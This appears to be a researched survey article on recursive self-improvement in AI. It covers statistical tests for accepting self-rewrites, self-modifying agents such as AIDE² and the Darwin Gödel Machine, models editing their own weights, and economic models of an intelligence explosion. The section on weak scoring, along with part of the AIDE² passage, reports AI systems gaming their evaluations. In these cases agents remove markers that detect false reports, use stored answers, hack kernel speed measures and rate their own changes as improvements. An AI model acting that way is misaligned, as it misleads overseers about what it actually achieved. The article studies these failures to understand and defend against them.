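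In 2016 Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced logical induction, a way of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements not yet proved or refuted. It treats the probabilities as market prices and adjusts them so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits while risking a limited amount. Over time, a reasoner using this method comes to consider it very likely that its axioms will produce no contradiction in proofs up to a given length, and it learns to defer to its own later probabilities. These guarantees hold only in the long run, and the method needs too much computation to be practical. It also does not choose actions, so it cannot by itself determine which successor to build.

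Probability helps because, as Stuart Armstrong pointed out in 2013, Löb's theorem does not apply to it in the same way. An agent can be 99 per cent confident in its successor's conclusions without being able to prove them. Armstrong did not turn this into a positive result about tiling. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) sketches some positive results for updateless decision theory, under which an agent takes the action it would have wanted to commit to before it learned what situation it was in.

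The simpler result covers an agent that chooses its responses to all situations at once. If its payoff depends only on its behaviour, it never does better by planning to modify itself, because some plan without modification leads to the same behaviour. But this agent does not really depend on a successor, since it has already made every decision.

A more realistic agent decides about one situation at a time, and may have a good reason to change. Suppose it has to press a red or a green button twice, with its memory of the first choice erased in between. It gets $10 for pressing green both times, $5 for pressing red both times, and nothing for pressing one of each. If it expects its other choice to be red, it will press red, although it would earn more as an agent that planned both choices together. Demski and colleagues rule out such problems with an assumption they call "bold and unjustifiable".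 Their theorems concern whether an agent has a reason to stay as it is, and do not help it find or recognise an improvement.

### From proofs to tests

According to *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026), practical self-improving systems have replaced the Gödel machine's guarantees with statistical approximations. Many keep the rewrites with the best benchmark scores. *Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) uses a stricter rule that limits the chance of *ever* accepting a rewrite that is no better than the version it replaces.

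The procedure separates finding a rewrite from confirming that it is better. Once a candidate looks promising, the system freezes it and the current version and runs them side by side on freshly drawn tasks. It adopts the candidate only if the evidence passes a threshold set in advance. Each attempt uses up part of a total error allowance, whether or not the candidate passes.

Suppose the total allowance for false acceptances is 5 per cent and the system will propose 100 rewrites. If all 100 were useless and each were tested at the usual 5 per cent level, about five would pass, and with independent tests the chance of accepting at least one would be 99.4 per cent. Dividing the allowance equally gives each rewrite a threshold of 0.05 per cent. The chance of any false acceptance is then at most 100 × 0.05 = 5 per cent, even if earlier results influence later proposals, as long as each test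 is valid for the rewrite it examines.

The stricter threshold requires more test runs. For scores between 0 and 1, Wu and colleagues give a number of paired runs that is always sufficient for one simple test:

*n* > (2/*μ*²) × (√ln(1/*α*) + √ln(1/*β*))²

Here *μ* is the true gain in average score, *α* is the threshold, and *β* is the chance of missing a gain of that size. With an 80 per cent chance of detecting the gain, the formula gives these numbers for each rewrite:

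| True gain | Pairs at a 5% threshold | Pairs at a 0.05% threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 1,800 | 3,200 |
| 5 percentage points | 7,200 | 13,000 |
| 1 percentage point | 180,000 | 324,000 |

For a five-point gain, the stricter threshold makes each test about 1.8 times as long. Testing all 100 rewrites takes 1.3 million pairs instead of 720,000, and each pair requires running both versions. A test designed for the particular data may need far fewer pairs. The size of the gain affects the length of a test much more than the threshold does, since detecting a gain one fifth as large takes 25 times as many runs.

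A system that doesn't know how many rewrites it will propose can set the threshold for attempt number *k* at 5 per cent divided by *k*(*k* + 1), because these thresholds never add up to more than 5 per cent. By the same formula, the millionth attempt would need about 37,000 pairs to detect a five-point gain, less than three times as many as in the example. A long chain of rewrites is therefore practical if the gains stay large. But Wu and colleagues show that if each test can provide only evidence of limited strength, the expected number of acceptances over the system's lifetime is finite.

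Their experiments give mixed evidence on whether the extra caution is worthwhile. In one, a program adjusted the settings of a numerical method over 40 rounds. Relying on a quick first test led to at least one bad acceptance in 76.5 per cent of 2,000 trials. The full procedure led to none and reached a slightly better final result, but used 8.9 times as many evaluations. Testing each rewrite separately at 5 per cent also led to no bad acceptances, with fewer evaluations than the full procedure. In a set of artificial examples, the shared allowance reduced false acceptances from 3 to 4 per cent of trials to about 0.2 per cent. Nearly all the false acceptances it prevented were of changes that made no difference, and it also rejected more useful changes, so the final results were worse.

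Wu and colleagues also tried the procedure on a real image-recognition network. The first candidate, trained further with smaller weight adjustments, was right on 3,941 test draws that its predecessor got wrong and wrong on 954 that its predecessor got right, so the system adopted it. The second candidate had looked 0.4 points better during development, but the system rejected it because the corresponding counts were 401 and 405. Each confirmation used 25,000 pairs and took about half a minute, compared with roughly four hours for all the training.

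Confirmation was quick because it tested finished networks. It established that one network was better than another, but not that the better network's training method would work better in future. Recursive self-improvement depends on the method, and certifying that requires a fresh round of training for each run, which took about 23 minutes per candidate in this experiment. At that rate, 13,000 pairs of runs would take about 14 months on the same graphics card. Repeated training runs usually give similar accuracy, so a less general test could use far fewer pairs, but certifying a learning algorithm would still take much more computing time than certifying a network it produced.

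### When a rewrite passes but is not better

No automatic test can accept every real improvement and reject everything else if it has to work for all possible programs. Moser and colleagues prove this by constructing a candidate program that runs the test on itself, then gives the wrong answer if the test accepts it and the right answer if the test rejects it, so the test is mistaken either way. Adding randomness does not help, and keeping the test secret only makes such a candidate harder to write.

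A time limit removes this problem, because a candidate that has to run the whole test first cannot finish in time. One can then find every improvement among a fixed number of candidates, as measured by their scores within the limit. But those scores can rise while real performance falls. For example, a program might be able to solve all 100 of its tasks but take longer than the limit on each, so that it scores 0. Each rewrite makes it solve one task within the limit but lose the ability to solve another. After 50 rewrites, it scores 50 but can solve only 50 tasks. Every rewrite passed the test without a trick or a statistical error. Moser and colleagues recommend occasionally repeating the evaluation with a longer limit, which would reveal the loss.

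Rewrites can also damage abilities that a system already has. *A Theory of Reliable Self-Evolution for Agent Harnesses* (Cai, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that rewrite their harness, which is the prompts, tools and code around a fixed language model. One rule in the paper approves a rewrite only if its gains on failed tasks outweigh the largest loss the rule allows on tasks the agent already solved. If the total allowance for error covers every step, the guaranteed gains add up over successive rewrites with high probability. But the rule limits how far the agent can improve. Suppose it allows performance on solved tasks to change by ten points on average. Once the agent succeeds about 91 per cent of the time, a loss of that size would lower its overall success rate by 9.1 points, while fixing every remaining failure would add only 9, so the rule can't approve any rewrite, even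 with perfect measurement. Measuring each candidate's actual losses raises this limit, but confirming ever smaller gains can take ever more testing.

The usual tests also measure task performance rather than recursive gain. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues found a mismatch between coding agents' benchmark scores and their potential for further self-improvement. A system could in principle test for recursive gain directly by having the old and new versions each try to produce improvements, but each observation would require a complete research attempt.

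Statistical acceptance also limits what a system may rewrite, because a certificate from the old test does not justify replacing the test itself. *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates* (Sengupta, 2026) confines changes to the harness and a small add-on to a fixed model. On 52 programming tasks, the full set of methods raised the number solved from 24 to 28 with one model and from 29 to 34 with another. Wu and colleagues let a system change its model, training procedure or task code, but not the evaluator, the confirmation data or the record of the remaining error allowance. By contrast, a Gödel machine could replace even its own proof searcher after proving the replacement useful.

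## What have programs that rewrite themselves achieved?

Programs built around language models have rewritten their own instructions and code since 2023, and in 2026 some models edited their own weights. Many of the rewritten versions do better on tasks that were new to them. There is far less evidence that they are better at rewriting themselves, which recursive self-improvement requires.

Nearly all of these systems run the same loop. One part, the improver, proposes a change. The system runs the changed version on some tasks, grades the results with a scoring rule, and keeps the change if the grade is good enough. The next round starts from one of the versions it has kept. A Gödel machine differs mainly in requiring a proof instead of a score.

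Liu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *What Improves, Who Drives It*, sort self-modifying systems by what they may alter. The easiest target is the text a model reads, such as its instructions or its notes on past mistakes. A system can also rewrite an agent's code, which controls how the model searches for a solution, which tools it uses and what it remembers. Both kinds of change can be tested immediately. Changes to the training recipe take longer to evaluate, because someone has to train a model with it first. A system can also write new values directly into a model's weights. Liu and colleagues treat the procedure that improves an agent as a separate target, since the agent can get better at its tasks while that procedure stays the same.

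### From EURISKO to AlphaEvolve

Douglas Lenat's EURISKO solved problems with rules of thumb that it could create, modify and evaluate itself. In 1981 it won the US championship of a space-battle game, Traveller TCS, with a fleet designed by simulating battles and learning from the defeats. It won again in 1982 under changed rules, according to Huxiu's *AI是如何一步步学着改进自己的？* (2026), a history on a Chinese technology site. Lenat had guided the work closely, and credited the win about 60 per cent to himself and 40 per cent to EURISKO. He later concluded that such programs needed much more knowledge before they could keep learning, and in 1984 began Cyc, a store of common-sense knowledge that people wrote by hand.

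The Self-Taught Optimizer (STOP), which Eric Zelikman and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts with a short improver program. The improver prompts a language model for better versions of any program it receives and returns the one that scores best. STOP then runs the improver on its own code and scores each new improver by how well it improves other programs. *Dalek* (2026) reports that average performance rose from round to round with GPT-4 but fell with weaker models.

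Jenny Zhang and colleagues applied the idea to a complete coding agent in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). Their system keeps an archive of agents, any of which can become the parent of a new one, so a mediocre version can still lead to a good one later. The best agent's score on SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software problems, rose from 20 to 50 per cent while the language model stayed the same. One successor, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, chooses parents by how well their descendants do, according to *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (2026). Another, Hyperagents, can also edit the procedure that proposes the edits.

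AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind introduced in 2025, uses language models to propose changes to programs and automatic tests to score them. It found a faster way to carry out a matrix calculation used in training Gemini, the family of models it runs on. This shortened Gemini's training by 1 per cent. The gain fed back into the system that produced it, but it was small and did not change how the models learn.

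### AIDE²

The most thorough experiment so far is AIDE², which Weco AI published in September 2026. *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents* (Srikanth, Zhao et al., 2026) describes its two nested loops. In the inner loop, a research agent receives code and a measurable goal, such as improving the accuracy of a model that the code trains. It edits and runs the code until its budget runs out, then submits one version. In the outer loop, another agent reads the earlier research agents' own code and their grades, then proposes a rewrite of the best one.

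The research agent sees a public score while it works but is graded on private data, so tailoring a solution to the public data does not help it. The grade is an average over three kinds of task: training models, solving puzzles like those in programming contests, and improving the code of other agents. Every research agent gets the same dollar budget for each task, which covers both the language model and the computation its solutions need. All the research agents used the same model, Gemini 3 Flash, so a higher grade had to come from better agent code or from luck.

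The system ran for eight days without human intervention. It tried 99 rewrites and accepted seven, between rounds 2 and 85, and the grade rose from 0.703 to 0.778. Weco's own research agent, which its engineers had developed over two years, scored 0.749 on the same tasks. Two more complete runs accepted fewer rewrites, two and four, but they show that the first run was not a fluke.

The original agent always worked on its highest-scoring solution and reread the full history of its attempts at every step. The final version divides its effort among five strategies, such as cautious changes and aggressive rewrites, and every five steps it takes the best solution so far in a new direction. It also reads short summaries instead of the full history, which made its prompts between 7 and about 50 times shorter on the external benchmarks and left more of the budget for trying ideas. Some of the new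 code does nothing, such as a rule meant to stop the agent from choosing a solution that scored high by luck. When Srikanth and colleagues replayed the external tests, they found that this rule had never changed a choice.

Even with private data, the outer loop can still select an agent partly by luck, because choosing the agent with the highest of many noisy grades favours agents that happened to do well on these particular tasks. Srikanth and colleagues therefore tested the agents on four external benchmarks that were not used for selection, covering programming contests, data-science competitions, research code and weather forecasting. The final agent matched or beat the human-engineered one on all four.

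The weather result is the most striking because none of the selection tasks resembled weather forecasting. In all three attempts, both the final agent and the version from round 47 found nearly the same improvement to a forecasting program. The original and human-engineered agents each found a comparable one at most once. But the round-47 version did better than the final agent on weather forecasting and the data-science competitions, so the last two accepted rewrites did not improve performance on every task.

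Reward hacking also fell. Srikanth and colleagues asked the agents to speed up kernels, the small programs that do a neural network's arithmetic on a graphics card. The agents saw only how fast each kernel ran by itself. The researchers then put the kernels into real training programs to see how much of the speed-up remained. The original agent hacked the measure in 55 per cent of cases, the round-47 version in 39 per cent and the final version in 32 per cent. The human-engineered agent did so in 39 per cent.

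These percentages correspond to 21, 15, 12 and 15 of only 38 cases. The fall from 21 to 12 is suggestive, but the three-case difference between the final and human-engineered agents could easily be chance. The cause of the fall is also unclear because the experiment did not test the rewrites separately. Every code-writing prompt in the final agent includes a reminder that private data will decide the score and that robust solutions are better, which may have helped.

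### Better agents or better improvers?

Weco's human-engineered agent proposed all 99 rewrites. The research agents it produced never took over the outer loop during the eight-day run, although Huxiu's *递归自我改进* (2026), a later survey on the same site, reports that they did. The run therefore produced a series of better agents, but the agent that improved them stayed the same.

Srikanth and colleagues ran what they call an ignition test to see whether a better research agent is also a better improver, as one might expect given that both jobs consist of editing code to raise a score. They put the round-47 agent in charge of the outer loop for three runs of 50 rounds, and the human-engineered agent in charge of three others. Both started by rewriting the same research agent. The average final grades were 0.780 with the round-47 agent and 0.782 with the human-engineered one. The round-47 agent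 got near its final grade in about 20 rounds, compared with 40 for the human-engineered agent, but the runs varied too much for three of each to settle which is the better improver.

Even a clear result would not have measured recursive gain directly, because the test compared the round-47 agent with a strong human-engineered agent rather than with the original research agent. The round-47 agent could be a much better improver than the original and still only equal the human-engineered one. Measuring the gain would require the original agent to run the outer loop too.

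The right way to compare an earlier improver with a later one is a swap test, as Chen, Zhu and Zheng (2026) call it in *Auditing the Product, Not the Recursion*. Both improvers receive the same starting system and the same budget, and independent tests then measure the systems they produce. The common starting point matters because a later improver normally works on a system whose easy improvements have already been made, so it might look worse than its predecessor even if it were better. For AIDE², researchers could have the original and final agents each spend 50 rounds rewriting the same research agent, then grade the results on the external benchmarks. A single swap test can show that the later improver is better, but researchers would have to repeat it over several generations to find out whether the gains grow.

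Such tests take many rounds. The six runs of the ignition test took 300 in total, three times as many as the eight-day run, and were still inconclusive. This may be why so few researchers do them. Chen and colleagues examined 90 studies that describe their own systems as recursively self-improving. Of the 26 studies that claimed a better improver, only 4 compared an earlier improver with a later one from the same starting point and on the same budget. Only 22 per cent of the 90 repeated the whole loop at least twice and tested the results independently.

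STOP's rewritten improver did better than the original with GPT-4, but not with GPT-3.5 or Mixtral, a smaller open model. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Wu, Xu and colleagues, 2026), a wider survey, concludes that systems have improved how they produce later updates "in limited settings". It does not conclude that such improvement reliably accelerates.

### Models that edit their own weights

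Rewriting an agent's code leaves its language model unchanged, but a model's weights can also be edited. *Same Fix, Different Weights* (2026) summarises a 2026 experiment in which Rikiya Takehi and colleagues had GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, read and edit the weights of another model. This was Qwen3.5-0.8B, an open model with 0.8 billion weights, which often repeated itself until it reached its answer-length limit. GPT-6 Astra traced the repetition to a pattern that two of the smaller model's layers were adding to its internal calculations, and subtracted it by changing 0.016 per cent of the weights. The smaller model's score on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, rose from 7.9 to 48.1 per cent.

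Fan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights*, gave a model with 27 billion weights access to a copy of itself. It could read the weights, write new values and test the result on practice problems, but could not use ordinary training. In eight sessions with a final check on reserved problems, it submitted an edit three times and withdrew five times. The best edit raised its accuracy on 490 unseen problems by 6.6 percentage points. Smaller models from the same family did badly. The one with 9 billion weights submitted an edit that lowered its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

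Each of these sessions started from the original weights, and an unedited copy did the editing, so the gains could not build on one another. *Self-WSP* (Ling, Zhong and colleagues, 2026) removed this limit for the 0.8-billion-weight model by having the edited model propose the next edit whenever an edit passed the test. In the best runs, accuracy rose from 11.8 to 62.2 per cent on a set of school mathematics problems and from 7.0 to 32.2 per cent on MATH-500. Six runs chosen in advance for each benchmark, and tested however they turned out, gained much less, averaging 24.7 percentage points on the school problems and 7.7 on MATH-500.

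| Who made the edit | Model edited | Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.8 billion weights | MATH-500 | 7.9% | 48.1% |
| The model itself, best run | 0.8 billion weights | MATH-500 | 7.0% | 32.2% |
| No model: best of 352 random edits | 0.8 billion weights | MATH-500 | 7.0% | 14.0% |
| The model itself, best of eight sessions | 27 billion weights | 490 unseen problems | 57.2% | 63.8% |

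The small model's edits apparently reflected little understanding of the task. Of its 11,580 proposals, 69 per cent were invalid, and it tended to edit whichever weights came first in its list. Its entire explanation for one successful edit was "The cost of one chair is $11", copied from a practice answer. When Ling and colleagues replaced the model with a program that made random edits under the same rules, the best results on the school problems were about equal, but on MATH-500 the model's edits did better than random ones.

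Another experiment kept the editor fixed and changed only the problem-solving copy. On average, this worked about as well as changing both, so the edited model had not become a better editor. The test used little compute compared with AIDE², and it is the clearest available example of a system that gets better at a task without getting better at improving itself.

Small edits worked so well because the original model failed to finish about 90 per cent of its answers. Almost all the answers that an edit made correct had previously been unfinished, so the edits mostly let the model use mathematical ability it already had. Finding such an edit does not require a language model. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) reports that a standard optimisation method found an edit comparable to GPT-6 Astra's while changing far fewer weights. When the 27-billion-weight model made its largest gain, by raising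 one setting by the same amount in many of its layers, it also left fewer answers unfinished.

### Changing how a model learns

A better training algorithm helps every model trained with it, including the one that runs the next improver, while an edit to a finished model helps only that model. *AI4AI-Bench* (Chi, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents can improve such algorithms. Agents received ten research projects, eight with a working training algorithm and two with a method for combining or shrinking finished models. An agent had four hours on one graphics card to improve the code, and could test its ideas with a quick approximate measure. The researchers then ran the code from scratch for up to 12 hours and scored the resulting model with an evaluation that the agent could not access.

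On the benchmark's scale, the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and a perfect result scores 1. The average over 290 attempts was 0.166, and the best of the six systems, Claude Opus 5, averaged 0.250. In 124 attempts, the result was worse than the existing algorithm. A score of 1 is impossible on some tasks, because it would require predicting every word of a text with certainty, so the scores understate how close the agents came to the best achievable algorithm. The study dates from August and does not include newer models such as GPT-6 Astra.

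The agents' choice of changes is more informative than their average score. Chi and colleagues had a language model classify 263 submissions. It found that 141 changed only how the training was run, for example its length or learning rate. The other 122 changed how the model learned, through a new objective, a new update rule, different data or a new source of correct answers. These 122 averaged 0.226, compared with 0.126 for the others. Stronger systems made such changes more often, so this difference does not measure the benefit of making them. The share of submissions with such changes rose from 8 per cent at the lowest reasoning effort setting to 64 per cent at the highest, which suggests that many agents could make them but did not try.

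The best submissions made large changes. In one project, the existing method trained a model by trial and error to solve puzzles, and the model solved 17 per cent of them. Several agents instead generated many puzzles, calculated the best move at each step and trained the model to copy those moves, which raised the success rate to 100 per cent. This approach works only where a program can calculate the best move.

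In another project, an agent first cut the time needed to test an idea from about 190 seconds to 0.38 seconds. This sped up every later experiment, as recursive improvement requires, but the benefit ended with the project because the benchmark keeps only the improved training code, and no later agent starts from a model trained with it.

### Why cheap scoring matters

These loops depend on trying many changes and discarding most of them. AIDE² spent about two hours on each rewrite and kept one in 14. Running 99 trials in sequence would take seven weeks if each were a 12-hour training run, and 99 years if each were a year-long clinical trial. Running trials in parallel saves time but not money, and new proposals can't build on the results of trials that are still running.

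Researchers often test self-improving programs on coding and mathematics problems because a computer can often score an attempt within minutes. Robots are harder because the time available on them becomes the main constraint when the loop runs on real machines. *ENPIRE* (2026) notes that most earlier self-improvement loops in robotics ran in simulation, where thousands of attempts a minute were possible. The record of success so far partly reflects which tasks are easy to score, so it is a poor guide to how fast such loops would work in medicine or on full-scale training runs.

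Even for programming tasks, most of the computation used for self-improvement goes into testing. Zhang, Li and Wang (2026), in *The RSI Tax*, counted the tokens that self-improving agents used on a series of software tasks. In the three systems that searched for better code or skills, verification accounted for 74.8, 78.1 and 93.6 per cent of the tokens used for self-improvement. Self-improvement used more tokens than doing the tasks in every setting tested. On one series, a system called EvoSkill used 182 million tokens to do 89 tasks and 497 million just to retest sets of skills it already had.

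Zhang and colleagues compared these systems with an agent that did no such testing. It kept one short page of notes, revised them after failures and used the new notes immediately. It solved at least as many tasks as the three systems in every setting, with 65.6 to 71.0 per cent fewer tokens on average. The reduction in tokens is more convincing than the gains in accuracy, some of which were tiny, such as 78.7 per cent against 77.5, a difference of one task out of 89.

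The comparison does favour methods that help quickly, because each series had only about a hundred tasks. In the same 89-task series, the agent that a system called Meta-Harness was rewriting used 30 million fewer tokens on the tasks than the note-keeping agent, but the rewriting itself used 578 million. At that rate, and with no further rewriting, the agent would have to do about 1,700 tasks to save as many tokens as the rewriting used. A company whose agent does millions of tasks could easily justify this. It could also spend much more on testing to get a better training algorithm, because it would use the algorithm in every later model.

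Confirming a further improvement also takes more test runs as an agent approaches perfection. Cai and colleagues proved that, in the worst case, the number of runs grows at least in proportion to one divided by the agent's failure rate, so an agent that fails 1 per cent of the time may need ten times as many runs as one that fails 10 per cent of the time.

One response is to test less often. *Evaluation-Free Recursive Self-Improvement for Coding Agents* (2026) describes ELITE, in which an agent builds several alternative versions of itself, reads their code and combines the compatible ideas. Simple checks confirm that the result runs, but ELITE does not use task scores to choose between ideas. Huxiu reports that ELITE raised an agent's score on a harder version of SWE-bench from 60.0 to 85.6 per cent. The Darwin Gödel Machine reached 86.7 per cent, but its search took 8.8 times as long. So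 a capable model can sometimes judge a change well enough by reading it, although people still had to run the benchmark to know that ELITE had worked.

### How loops exploit weak scoring

An improvement loop keeps whatever raises the score, including changes that exploit a mistake in the scoring. EURISKO gave its rules credit when they contributed to a discovery. One rule added its own name to the list of contributors whenever another rule discovered something, and soon had nearly the highest rating in the system.

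*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a system in which one language model rated the quality of code from 1 to 5 and another rewrote its instructions to bring the ratings closer to those of human experts. The second model replaced the entire marking guide with a meaningless placeholder. The first then returned text without ratings, and the testing program filled in a default of 3 for each missing one. The experts' average was closer to 3 than to the 4s and 5s the model had been giving, so the measured error fell from 0.96 to 0.92. The system adopted the placeholder as an improvement, although every part had worked as designed.

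When the Darwin Gödel Machine's developers asked it to stop agents from falsely reporting that they had used a tool, one agent got a high score by removing the markers that the scoring program used to detect false reports. In another of Wahi's systems, agents found stored copies of the correct answers, so their measured pass rate was 100 per cent when the true rate was 68 per cent.

Letting an agent judge its own changes is an even weaker check. In *When Do Agent Loops Mistake Stagnation for Progress?* (2026), an agent called its change an improvement in every round, so relying on its verdict meant accepting every change. A separate judge can help, but Chen and colleagues warn that testing on new tasks is not enough if the final test uses the same kind of judge as the loop, because both may make the same mistakes.

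The usual defence is to keep the scoring out of the agent's reach. Wahi runs agents in sealed environments, lets fixed rules overrule the judge, and adds test cases that are impossible to pass honestly, so a perfect score reveals cheating. AIDE² relied on private data, but this did not fully separate the agent from the scoring. In one task, a single failed test case made the private scoring script crash on all of them, and the final agent contained a patch that prevented this. The patch corrected a real fault, but an agent able to write it might also be able to weaken the scoring, and the outer loop would keep either change if it raised the grade.

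## When would software gains feed on themselves?

Most self-rewriting programs improve an agent while its underlying model stays the same. An AI laboratory can close a larger loop by using a better training algorithm to produce a more capable model, which can then help find the next improvement to the algorithm. Software progress would keep accelerating on its own if this help grew faster than the improvements got harder to find. The most detailed published estimate implies that the loop has a little over half the strength it would need for this, but the inputs are so uncertain that one plausible change to them is enough to put the loop at the threshold.

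### The condition for acceleration

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts from the economist Charles Jones's 1995 model of innovation, in which the rate of discovery depends on how much research people do and how much they have already discovered. For AI, algorithmic efficiency represents the total of past discoveries.

Suppose a laboratory's efficiency is 100 units and its researchers add one unit a month, or 1 per cent. If they still add one unit a month when efficiency reaches 200, that is only half a per cent, and the next doubling takes twice as long. If their earlier discoveries instead helped them add two units a month by then, every doubling would take the same time. The elasticity of new improvements to existing efficiency is 0 in the first case and 1 in the second. Economists have found values well below 1 in industries from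 agriculture to semiconductors, and studies of software have found the same. Progress would therefore slow if the number of researchers stayed fixed.

AI adds another route from existing efficiency to new improvements. More efficient training produces a more capable model from the same compute, and the model adds to the laboratory's research effort. The strength of this route is the product of the elasticities along it. If 1 per cent more efficiency raises capability by 2 per cent, and 1 per cent more capability raises the flow of improvements by 0.3 per cent, then 1 per cent more efficiency raises the flow by 0.6 per cent. The total elasticity, *E*, adds the two routes together:

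*E* = *d* + *u* × *v*

Here *d* is the direct effect of past discoveries on new ones, *u* is the elasticity of capability with respect to efficiency, and *v* is the elasticity of new improvements with respect to capability.

Progress feeds on itself when *E* is greater than 1. To see why, let *A* be efficiency, and suppose that the laboratory adds *k* × *A*<sup>*E*</sup> to it each month, where *k* depends on people and hardware that stay the same. Dividing by *A* gives the proportional growth rate:

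growth rate = *k* × *A*<sup>*E*−1</sup>

If *E* is above 1, the growth rate rises as efficiency rises, and if *E* is below 1, it falls. At exactly 1 it stays constant, which is ordinary exponential growth. Each doubling of *A* multiplies the growth rate by 2<sup>*E*−1</sup>, so the next doubling takes 2<sup>1−*E*</sup> times as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 12 months, the rest follow:

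| Doubling | *E* = 0.6 | *E* = 1 | *E* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| Second | 15.8 months | 12 months | 10.4 months |
| Third | 20.9 months | 12 months | 9.1 months |
| Tenth | 146 months | 12 months | 3.4 months |
| All ten together | 47 years | 10 years | 5.8 years |

If the people and hardware stay the same, a faster doubling also means less work for a comparable improvement, so an *E* above 1 implies positive recursive gain.

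A loop below the threshold can still speed up progress greatly. Suppose that *d* is 0, so that all of the 0.6 in the table comes through capability. Without that contribution, each doubling would take twice as long as the one before, and ten doublings would take more than a thousand years instead of 47.

### How strong is the loop now?

Nobody has measured *E* directly. Cunningham and colleagues rearrange the condition so that they can use existing data, and end up with three quantities whose product must exceed 1:

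return to research × research effort gained from capability × capability gained from efficiency > 1

The return to research is the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, over a period of steady progress. According to one 2024 estimate, efficiency triples every year. Cunningham and colleagues assume that research effort, which combines people, experimental compute and the compute for running AI researchers, also tripled every year. The return is then 1, so research effort must double each time efficiency doubles to keep efficiency growing at the same rate.

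They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a single scale that the research group Epoch AI builds from many benchmarks. Across past models, each doubling of training compute has come with a gain of about 4.5 points, and they assume that doubling efficiency is worth the same. So for progress to sustain itself, a gain of 4.5 points must double research effort, which is about 15 per cent more effort per point with continuous compounding. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would have met the condition if switching to the newer model had made its research 15 per cent more productive.

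The actual gain was probably smaller. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI made software engineers more productive at all. In a survey Anthropic published in April 2026, its staff estimated that AI had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold increase over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point. At that rate, doubling efficiency raises research effort by a little under half, but it would have to double research effort for the gains to feed on themselves. The product of the three quantities is about 0.56.

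The figure of 9 per cent could easily be too high or too low. People tend to overestimate how much AI helps them, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. That figure also describes only human work. If labour made up a third of research effort, as one estimate of training costs suggests, making it four times as productive would multiply the total by only about 1.6, or 3 per cent a point. But 9 per cent is an average over 16 points, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been rising. If research effort had grown 1.4-fold over the first ten points and the rest of the way to fourfold over the last six, the recent gain would be about 19 per cent a point, which is above the threshold.

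The threshold is just as uncertain, because it depends on the return to research. Genewein and colleagues cite an estimate that efficiency grows about sixfold a year, and a 2026 estimate for the whole process of developing a model is tenfold. If research effort still triples every year, these figures lower the threshold considerably:

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Return to research | Threshold per index point |
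|---|---|---|
| Threefold | 1.0 | 15% |
| Sixfold | 1.6 | 9% |
| Tenfold | 2.1 | 7% |

With sixfold growth the threshold is about equal to the estimated gain, and with tenfold growth the loop would already sustain itself. But research effort has probably grown faster than threefold in 2026, which would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown a hundredfold in six months. The published data are therefore not enough to tell which side of the threshold the laboratories are on. The laboratories could narrow the range considerably by publishing what they spend on researchers, experiments and running AI for research.

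The calculation also treats better algorithms and more training compute as interchangeable. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found in 2025 that algorithmic progress had been faster for large training runs than for small ones. If this remains true, better algorithms will add less capability when compute stays fixed. Cunningham and colleagues point out that laboratories may have found algorithms that favor large runs only because they kept buying more compute, and might look for different ones if they could not buy more.

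Their framework also allows a rough estimate of how strong the loop could become. According to figures derived from a 2023 study, one more index point has about the same effect as running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI researcher. If running AI researchers accounts for half of research spending, total research effort rises by about half as much, or 7.5 to 15 per cent. A laboratory would therefore have to spend at least half its research budget on running AI researchers to reach the 15 per cent threshold, and all of it if the lower figure is right. No laboratory publishes this share. The figures are also old, and they may not apply to models that can do things no number of weaker copies could.

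### Do discoveries get harder too quickly?

The most common objection to runaway improvement is that research has diminishing returns. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues showed in 2020 that doubling the density of computer chips every two years took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Thorstad makes this pattern a central objection to an intelligence explosion, and adds that exponential growth in computing power has often produced only linear gains in performance, for example in chess ratings. The AI researcher François Chollet argued in a 2017 essay that science already improves itself recursively, since discoveries lead to better instruments and methods. Yet its progress has been roughly steady while the number of scientists has grown exponentially.

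Bloom's evidence of diminishing returns is strong, but whether progress accelerates depends on how steeply they diminish. Over about 40 years, chip density doubled about 20 times while research effort doubled about four times, so the return to research was around 5. If each doubling of density had also doubled research effort, progress would have accelerated even though discoveries were getting harder. This figure covers all research spending, including equipment, so the return to labour alone would be lower.

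Chollet's comparison has a similar weakness. A discovery in physics does little to increase the number of physicists, whereas a laboratory that halves the computation its AI researchers need can run twice as many on the same chips. Ord (2026) mentions a closer parallel from human history in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The economist Michael Kremer found in 1993 that over the last million years, the growth rate of the human population rose roughly in proportion to its size. For most of that time, better technology supported a larger population, which in turn had more ideas.

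The point about chess ratings depends on the choice of scale. An Elo rating is logarithmic in a player's odds of winning, so steady growth in the rating means exponential growth in the odds. Ord observes that the same progress can show increasing returns on one reasonable scale and diminishing returns on another. The choice of scale is less of a problem for Cunningham and colleagues' condition, because changing the capability scale raises one of their quantities and lowers another, leaving the product the same.

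The return to research in AI itself is therefore what matters. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) uses Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill's estimates of this return for three subfields of AI research, with central values from 1.2 to 1.9. If AI did all the research, and doubling efficiency doubled the effective number of researchers, progress would accelerate at any return above 1.

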